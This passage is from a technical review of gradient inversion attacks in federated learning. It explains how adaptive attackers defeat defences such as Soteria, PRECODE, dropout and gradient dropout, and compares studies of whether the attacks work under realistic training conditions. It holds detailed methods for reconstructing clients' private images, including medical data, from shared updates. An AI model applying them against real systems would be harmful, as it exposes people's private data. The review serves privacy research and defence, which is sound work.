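In Sun and colleagues' tests, the defence made reconstructions unrecognisable without lowering accuracy, while noise or ordinary pruning lowered it by up to 6 points when defending against one attack and 9 against the other. Deleting 50 to 60 per cent of the entries in the defended layer was enough. But neither attack was adapted to the defence, and Sun's team stopped the one by Geiping and colleagues after 120 iterations.

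Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, left the defended layer out of the matching term and ran the search for 4,000 iterations. The attacker does not know which layer the client defends but can try each in turn. On a CIFAR-10 network where the defended layer held about 80 per cent of the weights, the remaining layers were enough to rebuild images almost perfectly early in training, though the reconstructions got worse over the ten epochs they tested. The share of features the client deletes makes no difference, since the attack ignores the whole layer.

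That network had two other fully connected layers that an attacker could exploit. In *Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout*, Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues tried the CI-Net attack on a harder case, a ResNet-18, which has only one fully connected layer. On ImageNet photographs, ignoring the defended layer raised the SSIM from 0.03 to 0.70, compared with 0.99 for an undefended update. On chest X-rays, it raised the SSIM from 0.02 to only 0.34, compared with 0.89 undefended. So the convolutional gradients can be enough for reconstruction, contrary to what Sun and colleagues found with an older attack, but losing the last layer can still make the reconstructions much worse.

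An attacker can also keep the defended layer and delete the same columns as Soteria from the gradient of the guessed image. When Luo and colleagues did this on MNIST, the PSNR of the reconstructions rose from 10.8 to 38.7 dB. In their larger CIFAR-10 test, Soteria gave no protection, with reconstructions at 24.1 dB compared with 23.9 dB for an undefended client.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue and colleagues got past Soteria without adapting the matching term. They reconstructed the distorted image that corresponds to the altered features, then repaired it with their clean-up network. The results were close to the original images.

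### The best possible attacker

Balunović and colleagues broke Soteria with a general method that approximates the best possible attack on a given defence.

They describe a defence as a probability distribution p(u | x), the chance that the client sends update u when its image is x. The attacker also has a prior p(x), sees u, and names an image. It succeeds if that image lies within a distance δ of the real one. The attacker's risk is the probability of failing, and the way to minimise it is to choose the point whose surroundings, out to distance δ, contain the most probability given u. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given u is proportional to p(u | x) · p(x). When δ is small, the best attacker therefore picks the x′ that maximises

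log p(u | x′) + log p(x′)

This is the usual matching term plus a prior term, but the defence determines the matching term. If the client adds Gaussian noise, log p(u | x′) is, up to a constant, the squared distance between gradients, the matching term in Zhu and colleagues' attack. Laplace noise gives the sum of absolute differences instead.

For a defence with no randomness, such as top-k pruning or a single step with an L1 penalty, p(u | x′) is 1 for every image x′ that would produce the update u and 0 for all others. The best attacker then picks the most plausible of those images, which an adaptive attack with a good prior already tries to do.

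Balunović and colleagues tested the idea on 100 CIFAR-10 images, attacked one at a time on an untrained network. In two of the four cases, the client set a random half of the gradient's entries to zero before adding noise. The noise hides which entries were zeroed, so the best attacker averages over both possibilities for each entry, that it was zeroed or kept. The table gives the PSNR, with each attack tuned separately for each defence.

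| What the client does to the gradient | Best attacker (approximate) | Squared distance | Absolute distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds Gaussian noise | 21.9 dB | 21.8 dB | 21.5 dB | 21.5 dB |
| Adds Laplace noise | 21.9 dB | 21.0 dB | 21.9 dB | 20.9 dB |
| Deletes a random half, adds Gaussian noise | 20.7 dB | 16.6 dB | 16.2 dB | 18.7 dB |
| Deletes a random half, adds Laplace noise | 20.5 dB | 16.3 dB | 16.1 dB | 17.4 dB |

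With noise alone, using the right matching term barely helps the attacker. With random deletion, it improves the reconstruction by 2 to 4 dB, and the deletion then reduces quality by only about 1 dB. Random deletion is not the same as top-k pruning, but the experiment shows that much of random deletion's apparent protection came from the attacker using the wrong matching term.

Balunović and colleagues broke two other defences, PRECODE and automatic transformation search. Automatic transformation search heavily distorts the training images before the client computes its gradient. Against this defence, the ordinary attack by Geiping and colleagues recovered good images during the first 10 to 20 training steps, but it no longer did so reliably by step 50.

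### PRECODE and its repair

Scheliga and colleagues introduced this defence in *PRECODE* (2021). It inserts two fully connected layers into the model, by default just before the last one. The first turns the features z into k means μ and k standard deviations σ. The client then draws k random numbers e from a standard normal distribution and computes b = μ + σ·e, and the second layer turns b back into features for the rest of the model. The client makes a new draw at every step and keeps it to itself. The loss gets an extra term,

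β · ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of b is from a standard normal one. It is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. Without it, training could shrink σ until the layer was no longer random. A single number with a μ of 0 and a σ of 0.1 adds about 1.8 to the divergence.

PRECODE adds a random layer to the model, so a gradient-matching attacker gets a different gradient every time, even for the same guessed image, and the search never converges. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, tested PRECODE on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network. It lowered the PSNR of the reconstructed images from 59.5 to 5.5 dB and the model's accuracy by 0.1 points.

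The gradients of the layers in front of the bottleneck still contain direct information about the input, although *PRECODE* argues that computing the loss from a random representation removes it. For the earlier neuron, with pixels of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and an error of −0.5, the random draw might change the error to 0.3. The client would then send 0.06, 0.27 and 0.12 for the weights and 0.3 for the bias, and dividing each weight value by the bias value would still return the pixels. Balunović and colleagues ran this attack on a fully connected network with PRECODE and recovered every image perfectly, with a PSNR above 150 dB.

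Scheliga and colleagues reply that a client can prevent the division by removing the biases from the model, which does not harm accuracy. For a single image, this hides very little, because the three weight entries are still in the ratio 0.2 : 0.9 : 0.4 and the attacker can recover the image up to an overall scale.

They also found an attack on their own defence that does not need biases. The attacker matches only the gradients of the layers before the bottleneck. On the fully connected network, this brought the PSNR back up to 49.5 dB, although the search took more than three times as many iterations. The attack worked less well on other models. With PRECODE in place, it reached 10.2 dB on a ResNet-18 and 10.8 dB on a vision transformer, compared with 16.3 and 31.0 dB without a defence. The gradients of the earlier layers are still affected by the randomness, because the errors that reach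 those layers have passed back through the bottleneck. In a fully connected first layer, this only rescales the gradient entries for each neuron, but the gradient of a convolutional filter combines errors from many positions, so the pattern of errors probably matters more.

To fix this, they add noise to the earlier layers' gradients or prune those gradients, and rely on PRECODE to protect the rest. The table gives results for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10. Where the client used PRECODE, the attacker ignored the random layers.

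| Defence | Test accuracy | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 59.5 dB | 1.00 |
| PRECODE | 59.8% | 49.5 dB | 1.00 |
| Noise of 0.01 on all layers | 59.8% | 18.7 dB | 0.63 |
| PRECODE, with noise of 0.01 on the earlier layers | 59.6% | 11.4 dB | 0.17 |
| Noise of 0.1 on all layers | 55.7% | 8.4 dB | 0.04 |
| 90% pruning of all layers | 55.3% | 23.5 dB | 0.87 |
| PRECODE, with 90% pruning of the earlier layers | 50.9% | 23.7 dB | 0.87 |

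The combination with noise protects better than the same noise alone and has almost no drawbacks, but the combination with pruning has no benefit. Scheliga and colleagues consider pruning unsuitable as a defence, for much the same reason as Xue and colleagues.

The repair assumes that an attacker has to ignore the random layers. But the draw e is only k numbers, 256 in these experiments, and the attacker can adjust a made-up draw e′ together with the image, minimising

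Dist(G(x′, e′), u) + α · R(x′)

where G(x′, e′) is the gradient that the model produces from image x′ when the draw is e′. The client's real image and real draw together fit the update perfectly, so no layer has to be left out. Luo and colleagues did this on MNIST, and the PSNR went from 3.6 dB to 57.4 dB, the largest jump among the five defences they tried. In their larger test on CIFAR-10, the mean squared error was 0.0056 without a defence and zero to four decimal places with PRECODE, so the clients would have been better off without it.

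For a single image, the attacker may not need to search for the random draw e. Both added layers are fully connected, so if they have biases, dividing each layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives that layer's input, which is z for the first layer and b for the second. The attacker can then use the model to compute μ and σ from z, and calculate e as (b − μ)/σ.

Scheliga and colleagues tested their repair only against the attack that ignores the random layers. An attacker who solves for the random draw could use the later layers again, where the repair adds no noise. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) replaces PRECODE's layers with a convolutional bottleneck that has low enough overhead to go near the front of the model. An attacker who ignores the random layers then has to discard most of the gradient, but one who solves for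 the draw would not have to discard any of it. The paper reports better privacy against three common attacks, on three kinds of model and six datasets.

### Dropout

Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability p at every training step. This makes the update sparse by zeroing whole rows and columns at random.

In *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) first ran the attack by Geiping and colleagues on models with dropout, then gave the attacker the client's dropout masks, which record which neurons were off. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

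| Model | Dropout rate p | Test accuracy | SSIM, masks unknown | SSIM, masks known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 54.7% | 1.00 | – |
| | 0.25 | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| | 0.50 | 38.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 64.5% | 0.87 | – |
| | 0.25 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| | 0.50 | 67.0% | 0.01 | 0.96 |

On the vision transformer, dropout raises accuracy by six points and makes the reconstructions worthless if the attacker lacks the dropout masks. An attacker who has the masks gets better reconstructions than from the model without dropout. Scheliga and colleagues attribute this to the zeros that dropout creates in the gradient, which match automatically once the masks are right and leave fewer values to fit.

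A real attacker has to find the dropout masks. Scheliga and colleagues' Dropout Inversion Attack starts from random masks and adjusts them along with the image, in the same way as Luo and colleagues' attack on PRECODE. A neuron is either on or off, but the attack lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, because forcing entries to 0 or 1 made the search unstable. Scheliga and colleagues report that it rebuilt client data with high fidelity on four kinds of model and three datasets. They also cite Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020), who found that dropout after the first fully connected layer makes the division attack recover more images from large batches. This fits with the attacks that exploit sparse activations.

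Dropout and PRECODE both fail because all the randomness in the update comes from a few hundred or a few thousand random numbers, while the update gives the attacker far more equations than that. Noise added to the finished gradient gives every entry its own random number, so the attacker gains as many unknowns as there are equations. This is why formal guarantees rely on that kind of noise.

### Gradient dropout

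Gradient dropout, which Sotthiwat and colleagues propose, falls between these cases. It changes the finished gradient, not the neurons. The client keeps each entry with probability p and divides it by p, and replaces the other entries with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The gradient it sends therefore equals the true gradient on average, and no zeros reveal which entries were replaced.

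In tests by Sotthiwat and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with three clients, this defence lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 89 to 88 per cent and kept the SSIM of reconstructions below 0.2. Plain noise that protected as well lowered accuracy by at least 12 points. On ImageNet photographs, the defence reduced the SSIM of the CI-Net attack's reconstructions from 0.99 to 0.02.

Their theorems, like those for pruning, concern the distance between the true gradient and the update. One shows that for a large model, the cosine similarity between the two is almost certainly no higher than about √p. With p = 0.6, an attacker who ignores the defence would measure a cosine distance of at least 0.23 even for the real image. The bound does not limit an attacker who accounts for the defence.

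Sotthiwat and colleagues tested two attacks designed for altered gradients: Mjölnir, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the gradient before inverting it, and the trained inverter of Wu and colleagues. Neither recovered more than rough colours and shapes from a small LeNet. The paper shows pictures from this test but no scores.

Neither attack tries to work out which entries are genuine, though this may be easier than it looks. Each random entry looks genuine by itself, but only the genuine entries are consistent with one another. For example, if the first layer is fully connected with 300 active neurons, the client trains on one image, and p is 0.6, the attacker can divide each neuron's weight entry for a given pixel by its bias entry. Both entries are genuine at about 108 of the 300 neurons (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The factor 1/p cancels, so all 108 divisions return the pixel's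 value. The other 192 results are scattered, so the attacker can find the pixel by looking for the value that recurs.

A ResNet-18 has no such first layer, but a similar argument applies to gradient matching. The real image reproduces about 60 per cent of the gradient entries exactly, which a wrong image almost never would, so an attacker could use a matching term that ignores entries with large mismatches. The closest evidence is Balunović and colleagues' experiment with random deletion, in which the best attacker lost only about 1 dB. Until someone tries such an attack on gradient dropout, its low SSIM scores are weak evidence of protection.

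### Penalties without an adaptive test

Three other proposals add a penalty to the client's training loss, and no one appears to have published an adaptive attack on any of them.

*Defense against Gradient Inversion Attacks using Kurtosis Regularization* (Aljanahi, 2022), a master's thesis, penalises the kurtosis of the model's weights or gradients. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. It is 1.8 for a uniform distribution and 3 for a normal one, and the penalty makes the values more uniform. An L1 penalty on the update does nearly the opposite, since an update that is 90 per cent zeros, with its other entries equal in size, has a kurtosis of 10. Aljanahi reports that the kurtosis penalty worsens reconstructions in the scenarios that most favour the attacker, reduces accuracy less than comparable defences, and protects better when combined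 with differentially private training at the same noise level.

If the client sends a single gradient, the server can compute and subtract the penalty's contribution in the version that penalises weights, because that contribution depends only on weights the server already knows. Any protection would have to come from how the penalty changes the model during training. With the version that penalises gradients, an attacker would have to include the penalty when computing the gradient of the guessed image.

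Su, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Federated Regularization Learning*, build a small simulated attacker into training and use it as the penalty. They also modify the gradient to protect it further and recover some accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report that the method resisted both gradient leakage and membership inference with negligible loss of accuracy, and they compare it with differentially private training. But the client learns to defeat one small network, and a real attacker can later train a larger one on the defended model's output, as Wu and colleagues did with their inverter.

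The third kind of penalty limits mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) applies it to split language models, where the client keeps the first and last few layers and a server runs the rest. The server tries to recover the client's text from activations while the model is in use, so no gradients are involved. The client passes its activations through a random bottleneck with the same KL term as PRECODE. This term is an upper limit on the average information the client's message carries about the text.

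The bottleneck is much better placed in the split model than in PRECODE, where the federated client also sends the gradients of the layers in front of the bottleneck, which depend directly on the image. In the split model, everything the server receives from the client's first layers has passed through the bottleneck. If the KL term is small, no attack on this data can recover much on average, however well the attacker knows the defence, although individual texts may still leak more.

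A second penalty pushes the client's last layers away from their public, pretrained version, so that the server cannot run the public version to read the model's answers. On financial questions with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the two penalties together lowered the attack's score from 0.88 to 0.01, where 1 is a perfect copy of the text. The quality score of the model's answers fell from 0.527 to 0.515. Sparsifying the activations without any penalty left the attack's score at 0.65. Results were more mixed on general questions, where the attack still scored 0.27 on a Qwen model and the quality score of a smaller Llama model's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.155.

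The attacks that Gu and colleagues compare start from the public version of the client's layers. A server could instead fine-tune its own copy with the same penalties and train an inverter on the bottleneck's outputs.

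## Do the attacks work under realistic training conditions?

Most of the attacks that broke pruning and similar defences were tested under easy conditions, with one image, one training step and often an untrained network. Real clients usually train on more images and for longer. Several research groups have concluded that reconstruction attacks barely work under such conditions. If they are right, even a weak defence might be enough. Others report recovering recognisable images under conditions they took from industry practice. Most experiments on both sides test undefended updates, a few test pruning, and none uses an L1 penalty on the update.

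### What the early attacks took for granted

Wang, Hugh and Li (2023), in *More than Enough is Too Much*, list the ways the conditions assumed by published attacks differ from those in working systems. Dividing a client's weight change by the learning rate gives the gradient only if the client took a single step of plain SGD. Momentum, weight decay and a changing learning rate all make this calculation inaccurate. An attacker can instead simulate the client's training, but must then also know the number of images, the batch size and usually the labels. Huang and colleagues had already shown how much one attack depended on knowing the labels and batch-normalisation statistics.

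Wang and colleagues also found that the code for several attacks replaces the network's default starting weights. By default, PyTorch draws the initial weights of a layer with n inputs from ±1/√n, which is about ±0.03 for 1,024 inputs. The attack code draws them from ±0.5, which makes the gradients larger and more revealing. With PyTorch's default weights, the attack by Zhu and colleagues returned noisy versions of single CIFAR-10 images, and with a trained network the images were hardly recognisable. Even with the wider range, the attack worked only from some random starting points.

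To compare defences, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the wide weights and the first round of training. They attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, by matching weight changes. The table shows the SSIM, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, for the attack by Geiping and colleagues.

| Client's data and local training | No defence | 80% pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 handwritten character, one step | 1.00 | 0.32 |
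| 2 handwritten characters, two steps | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 1 CIFAR-10 image, one step | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 16 CIFAR-10 images, one step | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A second local step weakens the attack, which recovered only one of the 16 images. The pruning results probably overstate the defence's strength, because Wang and colleagues do not describe adapting the attack to it. They conclude that reconstruction is close to hopeless in practice because real batches are "many magnitudes greater than 16". That seems too strong, because their own training runs used batches of 32. However, each CIFAR-10 client in those runs also took about 78 local steps per round, far more than in any of their attacks.

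The extended version, *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (2024), adds deeper networks and a further objection about batch normalisation. In training mode, a normalisation layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, while in evaluation mode it uses stored averages. Clients train in training mode, but the code for two well-known attacks computed the client's gradient in evaluation mode. When Wang and colleagues corrected this, the attack by Geiping and colleagues recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 models on CIFAR-100. Pretrained versions leaked a little more. A four-legged animal and a cup were recognisable in the reconstructions from a batch of eight images. A vision transformer resisted reconstruction even with a single image.

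Of the defences tested on the pretrained ResNet-18, 80 per cent pruning was the least effective. A malicious server also did much better than an honest one on this model. In the Fishing attack, the server alters the last layer so that one class dominates the gradient. The attack recovered an image from a batch of 128 if no other image in the batch had the same label, and pruning did little to prevent this. When two images shared the label, the reconstruction mixed their features. The attack failed completely when the server did not alter the model.

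### A systematic search that mostly failed

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) uses as its motivating case a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might expose patient data, and the providers did not extend the project. Most of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which makes federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in whether the attacks work.

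Valadi and colleagues tested the attacks under conditions that favoured the attacker. In nearly all tests, the client trained on one image for one step, and the attacker knew the label. The researchers also searched over attack settings, repeated each attack and looked for vulnerable images. They showed how to recover the client's exact batch-normalisation statistics when the client shares its running averages. By default, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's own value. The server sent out the old average, so it can compute the batch's value as 10 times the new average minus 9 times the old. For example, if the average moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch's mean was 0.80.

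| Model | Client's normalisation mode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | Training | Recognisable |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Training | Failed |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Evaluation | Recognisable |
| Swin-T transformer, one ImageNet photograph | Training | Rough shapes and colours |
| Swin-T transformer, two photographs | Training | Failed |
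| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, one photograph | Training | Failed |
| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | Training | Failed |
| YOLOv8-nano | Evaluation | Faint shapes |
| RetinaNet and DETR, object detectors | Either | Failed |

The order of two operations inside a ResNet block determines whether the attack works. Adapting a model to small images also matters. Swin-T and SwinV2-T leaked CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly after Valadi and colleagues reduced the models' early downsampling to handle 32 × 32 pixels.

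One test of why attacks fail, which needs little compute, gradually blends random noise into the real image. At each point, it compares a small step towards the real image with ten random steps of the same length, and records whether any random step reduces the gradient mismatch more. For YOLOv8-nano in training mode, at least one random step did so 97 per cent of the time, so the mismatch cannot guide a search that starts from noise towards the real image. In evaluation mode, no random step ever reduced the mismatch more.

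Valadi and colleagues conclude that gradient matching is unlikely to reconstruct training images from modern vision models, at least without a learned prior. But they tested only one target image per setting, and they chose the ImageNet image because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, which may make the other models look safer by comparison. They also judged success partly by eye, because the SSIM scores were close, at 0.39 for the partial reconstruction on Swin-T and 0.34 for the failed one on ConvNeXt-T. They warn that common medical-imaging models, which are small and process low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

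### FedLeak

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They surveyed federated learning studies and industrial software, particularly in healthcare, to find out how people train models in practice. Typical batches had 16 to 64 images, most models were convolutional, and about 70 per cent of projects started from default random weights. Clients usually took either one local step or one pass over their data. The attacker in their tests is an honest-but-curious server that knows the learning rate and batch size but not the batch-normalisation statistics.

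Their attack, FedLeak, changes how the search moves. Write x for the real image, x′ for the guess, D for the gradient mismatch and ∇D for its slope with respect to the pixels. Each step replaces x′ with x′ − η∇D, where η is the attacker's step size. Suppose that

(x′ − x) · ∇D > μ‖x′ − x‖²  and  ‖∇D‖² < L‖x′ − x‖²

The first condition means the slope points sufficiently towards the real image, and the second means it is not too steep. Expanding the square shows that one step multiplies the squared distance to the real image by less than 1 + η²L − 2ημ, so the guess gets closer whenever the step size η is below 2μ/L. With μ = 1 and L = 4, a step size of 0.25 removes at least a quarter of the squared distance. Fan and colleagues measured 2μ/L for an ordinary attack and found it very small and erratic, so almost any step size is sometimes too large.

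*Partial gradient matching* raises μ. Each gradient entry pulls the guess in some direction, and dropping the entries that pull weakly towards the real image increases the average pull. Computing every entry's pull would take too long, so FedLeak keeps the largest half of the entries in the guess's gradient. An entry's size correlated with its sensitivity to the image at about 0.74. The attacker can drop half the entries because a ResNet-10 for MNIST has 4.9 million weights, while a batch of 128 digits has only 100,352 pixel values.

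*Gradient regularisation* lowers L by adding a penalty on the length of ∇D, which steers the search through smoother regions. The exact penalty needs second derivatives of D, so FedLeak approximates it. It computes the slope at the guess, moves a short distance along that slope and computes the slope again, then adds 30% of the first slope to 70% of the second. If a pixel's slope is 2 at the guess and −1 nearby, the mixture is −0.1, so the pixel hardly moves. Where the two slopes agree, the step keeps its full length.

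FedLeak also uses an L1 penalty on the activations of the guessed images as a prior for the reconstruction, because many neurons in a trained network are near zero on natural images.

The table gives the PSNR for a pretrained ResNet-10 after one local step. Fan and colleagues attacked the model at six points in training, from the start to round 10,000.

| Data | FedLeak, batch of 16 | Best earlier attack tested, batch of 16 | FedLeak, batch of 64 |
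|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.1 dB | 11.3 dB | 19.8 dB |
| ImageNet | 20.1 dB | 16.3 dB | 19.0 dB |
| Skin lesions | 23.4 dB | 14.5 dB | 22.2 dB |
| Lung and colon tissue | 18.4 dB | 11.3 dB | 16.1 dB |

The attack weakened as clients took more local training steps. On the tissue images, the PSNR fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 15.6 dB after four and 13.6 dB after twelve, which is one pass over a client's 200 images. Three volunteers judged 20 per cent of the twelve-step reconstructions recognisable, compared with 0.35 per cent for the attack by Yue and colleagues. Larger networks leaked more. With batches of 32, the PSNR was 18.9 dB for a ResNet-34 and 17.7 dB for a ResNet-10, while a vision transformer gave 15.6 dB.

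The twelve-step result is less realistic than it looks. Fan and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.0001, a hundredth of the rate in Wang and colleagues' training runs. At that rate the weights hardly move between steps, so the update is close to a single gradient computed on 192 images. Fan and colleagues also score each real image against the reconstruction most like it, which can raise the score when there are 192 candidates and the tissue images look similar.

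In one experiment, FedLeak reconstructed images about as well from the largest 20 per cent of the gradient entries as from the full gradient, but very poorly from the smallest 20 per cent. A client that prunes the smallest 80 per cent of its update therefore still sends the entries that FedLeak needs. An L1 penalty would keep the same entries over a single step.

### Zeros in undefended gradients

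A gradient can be sparse without any defence. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026; a different group from Zhu and colleagues, 2019) noticed that the share of zeros in the gradient depends on how the network's weights are initialised, and that attacks do worse when that share is higher. They ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on single images with a ResNet-18.

| Starting weights | Zeros, CelebA-HQ faces | PSNR | Zeros, CIFAR-10 | PSNR |
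|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20.3% | 18.9 dB | 24.1% | 37.9 dB |
| Orthogonal | 21.3% | 17.0 dB | 26.6% | 28.2 dB |
| Normal | 24.0% | 13.3 dB | 28.4% | 22.7 dB |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 34.4% | 11.2 dB | – | – |

Across images, the correlation between sparsity and PSNR was −0.68 for faces and −0.48 for CIFAR-10. Zhu, Yang and colleagues call sparsity the primary source of the attacks' instability. The correlations don't establish that, because changing the starting weights also changes many other properties of the gradient.

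Their own attack has two stages. In the coarse stage, the attacker minimises the usual cosine distance plus a small extra term, the cosine distance over only those entries where the client's gradient is non-zero. This term has a weight of 0.05 and switches on after 18,000 of the 30,000 iterations. The fine stage starts from the best coarse result and minimises

1 − cos(g′, g) + λ₂ Σⱼ |g′ⱼ − gⱼ| / (1 + |gⱼ|)

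where g is the client's gradient, g′ the guess's gradient and λ₂ a small weight. The sum makes the attacker match the sizes of the entries as well as their overall direction. For entries much smaller than 1, the denominator is close to 1, so the sum is nearly the plain absolute difference.

With normal starting weights and single images, this attack reached 47.7 dB on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.5 dB for the best of six earlier attacks. On faces, the figures were 20.6 dB and 14.8 dB, and the fine stage accounted for most of the gain. So the sparser gradients still contained enough information to rebuild the images, but the earlier attacks had failed to use it. The attack also recovered recognisable faces when the client pruned up to 70 per cent of the gradient.

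The new attack's advantage disappears with larger batches. On batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, it scored an average of 10.9 dB across four kinds of starting weights, slightly below two older attacks and below the roughly 12 dB that a flat image in the average colour would score. Zhu, Yang and colleagues accept that leakage is worst when clients train on very little data per round, and that heavier local training may prevent the attack from working on large systems.

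### Several local steps

The sceptics' best argument is that the server cannot see the client's local training. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) explains that FedAvg updates are hard to invert because the intermediate weights are hidden, the client uses many batches, and the labels and weights change together from step to step. Its attack simulates the client's whole update. Song, Wang and Zuazua (2023), in *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, instead estimate the hidden weights by interpolation. They also give layers different weights in the matching term and tune these layer weights automatically.

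*Regularizing Gradient Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Averaging* (Jobic, 2025) adds a new regularisation term to the attacker's search and reports that it makes attacks on FedAvg more effective in computer vision. It follows a 2024 paper on the same problem, *Extending the Scope of Gradient Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Averaging*. All of these attacks improve on earlier ones, but the reconstructed images can still be unrecognisable, as the figures for FedLeak after twelve steps suggest.

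### Why the results disagree

The main studies differ in more than their attacks.

| | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Valadi and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Zhu, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 1 to 16, or 128 with a malicious server | 1, apart from one test with 2 and one with 16 | 16 to 64 | 1 to 32 |
| Local steps | One or a few | 1 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 8 |
| Client's normalisation mode | Training, with evaluation for comparison | Both | Training | Evaluation, usually |
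| Result with an honest-but-curious server | Little leakage | Mostly failures | Many recognisable images | Near copies of single small images |

Batch size and local steps affect results in the same direction in every study, but they can't explain why Fan and colleagues succeeded with 16 images when Valadi and colleagues failed with two. The activation function may explain part of the difference. When Zhu, Yang and colleagues adapted FedLeak to their own framework, it scored only 11 to 14 dB on single images. The adaptation may have reduced its quality, but they also found that FedLeak's released code, like Zhu and colleagues' 2019 attack, replaces the network's ReLU activations with smooth sigmoid ones. When they ran that code unmodified, FedLeak did much better and beat their own attack. Sigmoids never output exactly zero, so the swap also removes a source of sparsity. Using sigmoids this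 way isn't industry practice for image classifiers, which weakens the claim that FedLeak's protocol is realistic.

Their own results have the opposite problem, because the framework they used usually computes gradients in evaluation mode, the shortcut that Wang and colleagues criticised.

Training stage has a less consistent effect. FedLeak did better on random weights than on pretrained ones (19.6 dB against 17.7 dB on tissue images). Wang and colleagues found the same for LeNet, but the reverse for ResNets in training mode. The effect seems to depend on architecture and normalisation, so it isn't safe to assume that early rounds are generally the most dangerous.

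Researchers also disagree about what a failed attack means. Valadi and colleagues think the gradients of modern models often do not contain the image in usable form. When they started the search from the real image mixed with noise, the results for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T were only as good as the starting point. Fan and colleagues think the information is there and the search fails to find it. On a small ReLU network, they showed that a standard attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, while adding visible noise to the real image changed its gradient by less than 0.1. The attack's noisy output was therefore not another image that fit the gradient. This is convincing for that network, but for the large models, the tests of Valadi and colleagues would give much the same results whether the search got stuck or the gradient fit many images.

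The FedLeak and coarse-to-fine results give reason to expect that some of the attacks' current failures are temporary. The sceptical studies also cover only search-based attacks. The peeling attack of 2026 is algebraic instead, and it works on large batches from an honestly trained network, though it needs a single exact gradient.

The results also differ when the server is malicious, as in the Fishing attack. *Hear No Evil* (2025) reports that clients can detect such servers by running a statistical check on the model's weights before training, even when the server's modifications were learned. But the server normally also chooses the architecture, the batch size and the number of local steps. A malicious server could choose a vulnerable but ordinary-looking configuration, much as Badiya and colleagues did with positional embeddings, and no check on the weights would detect it.

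### Testing a penalty where the attack works

Du and colleagues conclude that attacks are limited in practice and that even simple gradient processing can be an effective defence. These claims need separate evidence, because an attack that fails on an undefended update will also fail on a defended one, and that failure is not evidence that the defence works. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier defences for the same reason, since their designers had not shown that the attack worked in practice before defending against it.

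Their own table contains an example. The 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues scored an LPIPS (higher means a worse reconstruction) of 0.67 on 16 CIFAR-10 images with no defence. It scored 0.69 with 80 per cent pruning, and between 0.69 and 0.71 with four other defences. Someone who saw only the defended scores would think all five defences worked, when the attack had already failed without them.

A useful test of an L1 penalty on the update would start with small batches and one local step, in a model that has been shown to leak in training mode. Testing only FedAvg with dozens of local steps would currently show very little, because no published attack is strong enough in that setting to serve as a baseline. If the attack does no better than a flat image even without the penalty, the experiment can measure how much the penalty reduces accuracy but not whether it protects the data.

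## Which defences hold up better against an adaptive attacker?

An L1 penalty and top-k pruning both follow a fixed rule that an adaptive attacker can copy, and neither guarantees privacy. Random noise is harder to copy, because even the real image's gradient doesn't exactly match the noisy gradient the client shares, and any image with a nearly identical gradient matches it about as well. Differential privacy provides a way to calculate how much noise is needed for a chosen level of privacy.

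### Differential privacy

Let M be the randomised procedure that turns a client's data into an update, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible updates,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. To meet the definition, the client usually first clips each record's gradient g to a maximum length C, replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), so that no record can move the average far. It then adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry of the average, scaled to the most that one record could move it.

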